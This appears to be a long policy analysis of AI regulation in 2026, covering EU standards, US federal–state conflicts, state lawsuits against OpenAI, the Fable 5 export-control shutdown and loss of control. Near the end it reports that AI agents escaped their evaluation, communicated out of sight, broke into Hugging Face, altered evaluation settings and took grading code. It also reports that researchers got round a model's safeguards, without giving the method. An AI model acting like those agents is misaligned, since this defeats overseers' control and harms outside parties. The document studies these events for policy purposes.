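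Hadfield and Clark objected that many of the details are value judgements. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply for jobs, and 400 of the younger and 300 of the older applicants are suitable, judging by the employer's past ratings. Software that reproduces those ratings perfectly will shortlist 400 and 300. By those ratings, it makes no mistakes about either group, so it passes a standard that compares error rates. But it shortlists older people at 75% of the rate for younger people, so it would fail a standard that required at least 80%, which American agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for race and sex.

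To reach 80% without shortlisting fewer younger people, the software would have to shortlist another 20 older applicants who are rated unsuitable. Whether that is fair depends on whether the past ratings were biased, and on how far an employer should go to correct for any bias. A statistician can calculate both measures but has no special authority to choose between them.

Defenders of the system may reply that a standard can specify how vendors should measure and record such gaps and leave judges to decide which ones are unlawful. The Commission also reviews each standard before it takes legal effect. The presumption covers only compliance with the AI Act, so an applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination.

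This is a good reply as long as the standard contains no pass mark. Vendors will want one so that they know when they have done enough. Even a standard without one must specify which gaps to report, and gaps that nobody reports are hard to challenge. Trade unions and consumer groups can comment in the European committees, but the national standards bodies vote. It would be safer for legislators or equality bodies to choose the measure and the limit, and for engineers to write the test method.

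### What the Act asks of the most capable models

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, come under separate rules. Every developer must document its model, help the businesses that build on it understand its limits, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model was trained with enough computing power to count as a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The 2026 delay did not affect these duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The AI Office has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

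The code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Discrimination is not one of them, though a developer may have to consider it if the effects are large enough.

The code leaves the most important judgements with the developer. The developer defines its own levels of risk, says which it will accept, chooses its tests and safeguards, and decides whether to release the model. It must explain these choices to the AI Office and should normally bring in outside evaluators. The code is more demanding than a framework the developer writes only for itself, because officials can reject the explanation. But officials are still responding to the developer's limits rather than setting their own.

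Signing the code also gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, because it carries no presumption of conformity. The Commission could have made the code valid across the whole EU by a formal act until legislators removed that power as unnecessary in the 2026 amendment. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must still obey the Act and can show its compliance in its own way.

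### The federal case against state laws

The Trump administration argues that the United States needs less law on these risks and that states are passing too much. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the law firm Proskauer describes as setting up a process to discourage, challenge and potentially preempt state AI laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order therefore set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and told officials to identify burdensome state laws and look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

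In its March *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House (2026) asked Congress to create no new AI regulator and to rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards". It also asked Congress to replace burdensome state laws with one light national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". Under the proposal, states could no longer regulate how companies develop AI. They could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, and could set rules for their own use of AI.

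The economic argument for replacing separate state laws with one national rule is sound. If adapting a product to each state's law cost $100,000, selling in all 50 would cost $5 million. A large vendor could easily absorb that, but a start-up with $2 million could afford to enter at most 20 states. Congress would have to pass the national rule, however. If federal law merely removed the state rules, vendors would save the money, but applicants would have to rely on older laws.

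The framework does propose some new rules, mainly for children. AI services that minors are likely to use would need age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm. For fraud, it proposes stronger enforcement against people who use AI to impersonate others. It also proposes that states should not punish developers for a third party's crimes. That is fair to a developer who could not have known about the fraud, but a pensioner who has sent money to a cloned voice may be unable to recover it, because the criminal may be abroad, untraceable or penniless. By Shavell's tests, liability that falls only on such criminals deters very little.

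### Colorado

Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would require employers to have risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments and annual reviews, and make disclosures (Proskauer, *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law*, 2026). The law also covers decisions about mortgages and student admissions. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

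Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department (2026) objects to the law's treatment of "disparate impact", an unintended disadvantage to a protected group. It argues that a company can prevent this only by treating people differently according to race or sex, and that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids such treatment. It also objects that the law exempts algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

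If the groups in the invented shortlist were black and white applicants instead of older and younger ones, Colorado would see possible discrimination in the 75% rate, while the Justice Department would see it in the adjustment that adds 20 people to the list. Better testing won't settle this disagreement, because both sides could agree on every number.

The dispute also weakens the claim that existing law is enough. American employment law has recognised disparate impact since a Supreme Court decision in 1971, but in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Private claims are still possible. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue a joint claim against Workday, a large vendor of hiring software. The case shows that existing law can apply to such software, but it took more than two years to reach that stage.

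Colorado partly retreated. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court paused enforcement of the law. It also reports that a compromise bill would remove the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and move the start date to January 2027. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, already had doubts about the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The retreat therefore shows only that the original rules had few determined defenders, not that the federal argument was legally correct.

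### The states' answer

State officials, many of them Republicans, reply that protecting their residents is their job. Idaho Attorney General Raúl Labrador publicly opposed federal "overreach" on AI a few weeks before Trump's order. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general demanded better safeguards and testing from chatbot companies in December 2025.

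The break-in at Hugging Face gave the states another reason to act. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The states argue, as a practical matter, that Congress has not yet provided protection to replace theirs. California has gone further with SB 53 and New York with the RAISE Act, but an attorney general can sue without a new AI law.

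### Eight lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Seven of the eight are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and repeated long passages word for word, but each filed in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June.

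According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI made its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

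OpenAI responds that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls, break reminders and, since August, a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It says no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the teenage version, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

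The cases are at an early stage. In Florida, OpenAI is trying to keep the dispute away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. California also sued OpenAI in November. The suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

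One advantage of regulating through the courts is that an attorney general can sue on behalf of a whole state. The outcome then doesn't depend on whether a grieving family can afford a lawyer or whether a thousand people with small losses can find each other. The state can also force the company to produce internal documents, which may show what it knew about the dangers.

Deception law is poorly suited to making products safer, however, because a company that loses for promising too much can comply by promising less. The states want more than revised promises. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they are asking for penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Judges often decide whether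 an advertisement was misleading, but they have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned and no technical staff to devise one.

Ten state courts, including California's, could also rule differently on much the same questions. That would create the patchwork that the White House complains about, without any legislature having voted for it. A settlement would avoid this but would bind only OpenAI. After similar state claims, Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures. It then urged its competitors to adopt the measures too, but they had no obligation to do so.

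The March framework would allow much of this litigation, since it lets states enforce general consumer protection laws. It would probably block the demands about self-improving models and Iowa's claim about testing, because those concern how a company develops AI. Claims that ChatGPT helped users plan attacks could also fail if Congress stopped states from penalising developers for other people's crimes.

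European users will also be able to go to court. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must bring in a new product liability law that treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. An injured user will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

### China and Japan

China regulates many of the same chatbots mainly by controlling their output. Its 2023 interim measures require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and hold the provider responsible for the output. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the state. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination, including age discrimination. A 2024 technical standard lists both discriminatory and political answers among 31 risks, and sets a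 pass mark of at least 90% acceptable answers in a sample.

This gives the state far more control over a public chatbot than European or American officials have, because the government's first concern is political stability. It does little for the job applicant, because the measures cover services offered to the public. Software that an employer uses internally can fall outside them, and the applicant would then have to rely on China's data protection law.

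Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 mainly to encourage AI research and use, amid worries that the country was falling behind. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies, but the law contains no fines. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance. Otherwise Japan relies on its existing laws. One of them forbids employers to set age limits for most jobs, but an applicant would have to find out that hiring software had applied an age limit.

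## Hacking capability: the US government's interventions of 2026

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to leave AI to existing agencies and industry-led standards. Three months later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from customers worldwide. The administration wanted fewer rules for chatbots and hiring software, but it had decided that it could not leave companies to manage the risk of hacking on their own. It had no law written for this purpose and no agreed way to tell when a model was too dangerous.

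### What models could do by spring 2026

Models improved at hacking very quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* reported that scores on a hacking test had risen from 27% to 76% during 2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that it at first refused to release to the public because the model could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Concern about Mythos led to the executive order President Trump signed in June, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that only the most skilled human experts are better than a later version, Mythos 5, at finding and exploiting flaws.

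Because the same ability helps with repairs, it matters who gets access first. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. OpenAI wanted to give access to a wider group. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes OpenAI's April plan to vet users, including local governments and smaller infrastructure providers, and give them access in tiers.

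Giving more organisations access to a model makes misuse more likely, but limiting access leaves out organisations such as rural hospitals, which may run the same software as large hospitals with fewer people to fix it. A company choosing its own partners has little reason to consider the risk to those it leaves out, so the government has an interest in who gets access even if it never tests a model.

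### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

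A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30-day period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be weeks before public release, though some news reports described it as a period before public release.

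Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order gives officials no new power to delay the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at advising on biological weapons would fall outside this process.

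Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share flaws they found and decide which to repair first. Other agencies would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. These are public goods that companies would probably undersupply, but the order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

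The Congressional Research Service also says the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would also give hackers a new target.

The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it.

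### Eighteen days in June

The government's first big intervention after the order did not use the new procedure, which agencies were still designing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence for access by any foreign person; Anthropic withdraws both models |
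| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick ends the licence requirement |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic considered Fable 5 fit for public release because of its safeguards, which included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests, so that they would also catch slightly disguised attacks.

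Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. the next day.

The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The government had not explicitly ordered a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no other quick way to comply.

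Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also caused more refusals of ordinary coding requests. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The same article cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

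### Stopping first and testing later

The government published very little of its reasoning. Lutnick's letter cited national security without specifying the danger, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the government's case more fully in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that if officials thought a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious response was to cut off access immediately and settle the technical merits later.

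Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It later reported that models less capable than Fable 5 had also found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

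This comparison matters more than how capable Fable 5 was. Stopping a model is worth the cost if

(chance of an attack with the model available − chance without it) × harm > cost of stopping

Suppose an attack would do $5 billion of damage and a shutdown costs Anthropic and its customers $20 million a day (both figures are invented). A two-day shutdown costs $40 million, so it breaks even if it lowers the chance of an attack by 0.8 percentage points. An 18-day shutdown costs $360 million and has to lower the chance by 7.2 points to break even. If attackers can get the same help from another model, neither shutdown lowers the chance by much.

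Officials couldn't know on the first evening whether the claim was true, so a short stop is defensible. But they could have tested it within a few days by giving the same task to other models. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from its own results, which makes them weaker evidence. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is evidence that the safeguards work well overall, but it doesn't independently confirm the comparison with other models.

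Officials still had some reason for caution. A minor jailbreak may lead researchers to a more serious one, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials may also have had intelligence they couldn't share. But a secret finding is hard to distinguish from no finding unless someone independent can examine it.

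The licence requirement was also a poor fit for the danger, because it applied only to foreigners, while Amazon's method would presumably have worked for an American criminal as well as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the supposed flaw unfixed. Meanwhile, foreigners could use Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick had no power to switch off.

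The order also applied to only one company. On June 22, ten days into the shutdown, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was giving vetted security specialists a more capable and more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Vetting makes this less risky than a public release, but the ordinary GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, though Anthropic had found that it could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do.

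Rasser criticizes the process, but he doesn't take Anthropic's word for its safeguards either. He objects that the United States had no trusted way to evaluate Amazon's claim and no remedy between doing nothing and a near-total ban, so the government ended up taking one technology company's word over another's. He calls this the very definition of regulatory capture, which overstates the case, since nobody has shown that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic. But Amazon also develops models, and a less scrupulous rival could easily abuse a process that lets the government act within a day on an unchecked report.

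### Was access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially notify a company that a particular export now requires a licence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented, because Lutnick used rules on sensitive technology transfers to cover people who merely use a model.

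The usual rules cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that a conversation with Fable 5 qualifies. The user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. Under the Commerce Department's 2016 guidance, potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

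Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, a risk Anthropic itself has often warned about. But under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program isn't a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model through its answers wouldn't make every answer an export.

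The department also cited a rule on military intelligence users from listed countries, yet its order covered nearly all foreigners. The Biden administration had planned a specific export category for model weights, which might have provided a firmer basis for the order, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel. The order's legality matters for the next case, because a company is less likely to challenge an order in court if negotiating would restore its product sooner.

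### The government as customer and regulator

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rasser reports that a senior official, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" on social media, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

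The courts have disagreed about the label. In August, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

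The Pentagon's position is reasonable up to a point. Any customer can reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, and an army has good reason to worry about software that its maker could change or restrict during a war. But Hegseth also wanted other companies to stop using the supplier, which takes the power of a state.

The government wanted fewer limits on what Claude would do for it as a customer, but as a regulator it wanted stronger limits on what Fable 5 would do for other people. These demands can be consistent, because a government may trust itself more than strangers, but they still give officials a conflict of interest. Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a separate memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore has instructions to obtain these models while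 also deciding which ones are dangerous enough to need a review.

Some people see the June order as retaliation. Rasser thinks an outsider could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The evidence is circumstantial. Amazon's report gives a separate explanation for the timing, and the government backed down within three weeks. But Anthropic can't rule out retaliation, and the government can't easily disprove it, because no published standard showed that officials would have treated another company the same way.

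### The framework that few people could read

The agencies completed the voluntary review framework on August 1, as the order required. The White House announced the completion two days later without disclosing the document, the tests or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The White House then showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers.

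In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed. A large developer that knows how the review works can plan a release around it, but a start-up may discover late that it should have set aside a month. The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

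Even if the test questions have to stay secret, officials could publish how to apply, how long a review takes, which agency decides and how to appeal.

According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the plan also exempted lower-cost "open" models. The exemption would spare small developers, and a cheap model is less likely to be the best at hacking. But a developer can't recall an open model, so a check before release matters more for open models than for Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off within hours. A threshold based on ability would be safer than one based on cost.

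### Proposed repairs

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own legal power to impose emergency remedies and the same process for every developer. It would need enough money to do its own technical work, protection against capture, and eventually agreements with allies to recognise each other's reviews. Rasser expects the objection that industry or politicians would use such an agency for their own purposes, and replies that June showed how exposed the existing system already was. This is a fair answer as long as Congress gives the agency some independence. If the president could dismiss its head at will, the agency might make the next shutdown easier.

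Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond tools that are already widely available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
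- How much effort would it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could somebody else get hold of the method?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first question. A government could match its response to the score. For a low score, it might give the developer a deadline to fix the problem while the model stayed on sale. For a higher score, it might restrict the riskiest features, and only the highest scores would justify withdrawing a model. Public officials should decide the remedy for each score, since developers would prefer the mildest one.

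The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller fix, in which the government's standards agency would publish criteria for trusted partners. A local water company could then check whether it qualified, and a developer and an agency would find it harder to reserve early access for favoured firms.

OpenAI has moved towards binding rules in stages. On June 3, a day after Trump's order, it released *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which would make CAISI the main federal body for frontier safety. According to longform.social, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but officials could not approve or block them. The public and the courts would still learn what a developer knew, but the evaluation wouldn't have helped officials who believed in June that they had to act that evening.

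The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds other gaps in OpenAI's blueprint. The blueprint uses "severe risk" to trigger several duties without defining the term, and it leaves CAISI to develop the measurements later with the companies it would measure. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covered.

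In October, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed security duties for the whole industry. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* would have governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. This sensibly gives the job of fixing a weakness to whoever can do it most easily. A hospital can control its staff's passwords and a hosting company can spot suspicious use, but neither can retrain the model. The proposal also spreads the burden widely, which suits OpenAI. Duties on users or hospitals would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside its own evaluation, so developers would need the strictest rules.

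OpenAI also says this is urgent because defenders have a temporary advantage. They can use the best models to repair their systems before equally capable ones become widely available to attackers. If so, a slow statutory process would use up some of that time, and Congress might do better to impose a few security duties soon than to wait for a complete licensing system.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would go further than OpenAI. Federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, much as officials already grade nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would come with required safeguards, independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as hacking. Six months is very little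 time, given how hard it has been to define a severe risk, but even a rough published scale would give companies more warning than Anthropic had.

### Had voluntary review become approval by December?

A developer could still legally release a model without showing it to the government. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, which implies that the law did not yet require it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* likewise objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

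The leading American developers nonetheless had strong reasons to take part. OpenAI agreed to the voluntary review within days of the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). When Anthropic got its models back, it promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, and dedicated staff and computing power. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an open question.

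Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become an expected standard of care. A court might ask why a developer skipped a review that all its competitors accepted. That possibility puts pressure on developers to have their models tested, but it is a weaker constraint than needing permission. Officials did approve the partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26, but under the export order, which they lifted four days later.

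The secrecy makes it hard to say how strong the pressure became. Officials could have asked a company to delay a model or change its safeguards, and the company could have agreed, without either announcing it. A developer that refused would not have broken any rule under Executive Order 14409, but it would have had to consider the risk of a letter like the one Anthropic received.

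## Loss of control and the pace of development: companies or the state

The Fable 5 dispute concerned a model that customers were already using, so Amazon, Anthropic and government testers could all examine it. AI agents can escape control much earlier, inside the company developing them. Only the developer then has the activity logs, the engineers who know the system and the power to switch it off, though outsiders may suffer most of the harm. A developer that stops to investigate also gives its rivals time to catch up.

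This makes loss of control the most contested of the four example risks. People who stress knowledge would leave it to developers, and people who stress harm to strangers would give it to the state. They also disagree about how large the risk is. ITIF called the dangers of superintelligence hypothetical, while a broad coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders in September that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". No catastrophe has yet happened that could settle the argument.

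Much of the debate is about speed. If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, each generation could speed up the development of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. People would have less time to find faults in each model and would understand less about how it was made. Some researchers and executives therefore want to "pace" development, which means controlling when developers reach a given level of capability.

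### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of agents escaping a developer's control. METR investigated it the following month, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

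According to a company account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on other agents' work on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's own research machines, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

OpenAI therefore had the knowledge, the control and a strong selfish reason to contain its agents, and it still failed. Economic theory mostly predicts that a firm will neglect harm to outsiders. OpenAI also failed to protect itself, so making developers pay for outsiders' losses would not have been enough. Somebody has to notice the problem and persuade managers to act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

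Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic found four cases of its own, and Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its environment during testing. Since three leading companies have been affected, one careless team is unlikely to be the cause.

The break-in is weaker evidence that officials would have done better. CAISI mainly examines models that developers choose to show it, and these agents were running in an internal evaluation. But METR's investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot about an incident within weeks if they have access to the evidence. This supports putting independent people inside the companies, whether or not the state employs them.

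California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

Liability for negligence generally depends on whether a careful company would have foreseen that kind of harm, so evidence of ignored warnings would help California. Even if OpenAI persuades a court that nobody could have expected the attack, the next developer will find that defence much harder to use. The suit could therefore make all developers more careful, but it came four months after the attack, and a court would be no help while agents were still loose.

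### The White House Accord

President Trump's main response was to ask the companies to control themselves. On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

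1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

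The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the Accord only "a start".

The Accord does address what went wrong at OpenAI. Its controls apply during training, so they don't depend on a check at release. An engineer whose manager ignored unusual traffic could take the matter to the internal team, the auditor or the board. But the Accord sets no penalty for a board that does nothing about a warning. Directors also answer to shareholders, who lose money if a rival releases its model first.

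In early December, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by December 31 each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

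The auditors would start a month before those minimum standards were due, so at first they might have little to audit against. The companies would also choose their own auditors, as Enron chose Arthur Andersen, which approved its false accounts. But the auditors would start three months after signing, which is much faster than passing a law. If they publish their findings, Congress will also have better evidence for writing one.

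### Employees and executives ask for rules

Many people in the industry don't think voluntary checks are enough. In a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees urged the US government to support international work on the technical and regulatory tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Office of Congressman Whitesides counts more than 1,300 signatories, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists.

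They asked for tools, which is much less than a pause. Their support still matters because they can see how fast the work is going. Chief executives may want a slower pace and still not slow down, because in the race that Bova and colleagues modelled, a company that holds back alone loses. Signing a request for common rules is therefore consistent with continuing to race until the rules exist.

Whitesides' Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a modest response. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. This would give officials earlier warning but no power to act on it.

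Amodei asks for much more in the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. It sets out five principles for a law:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
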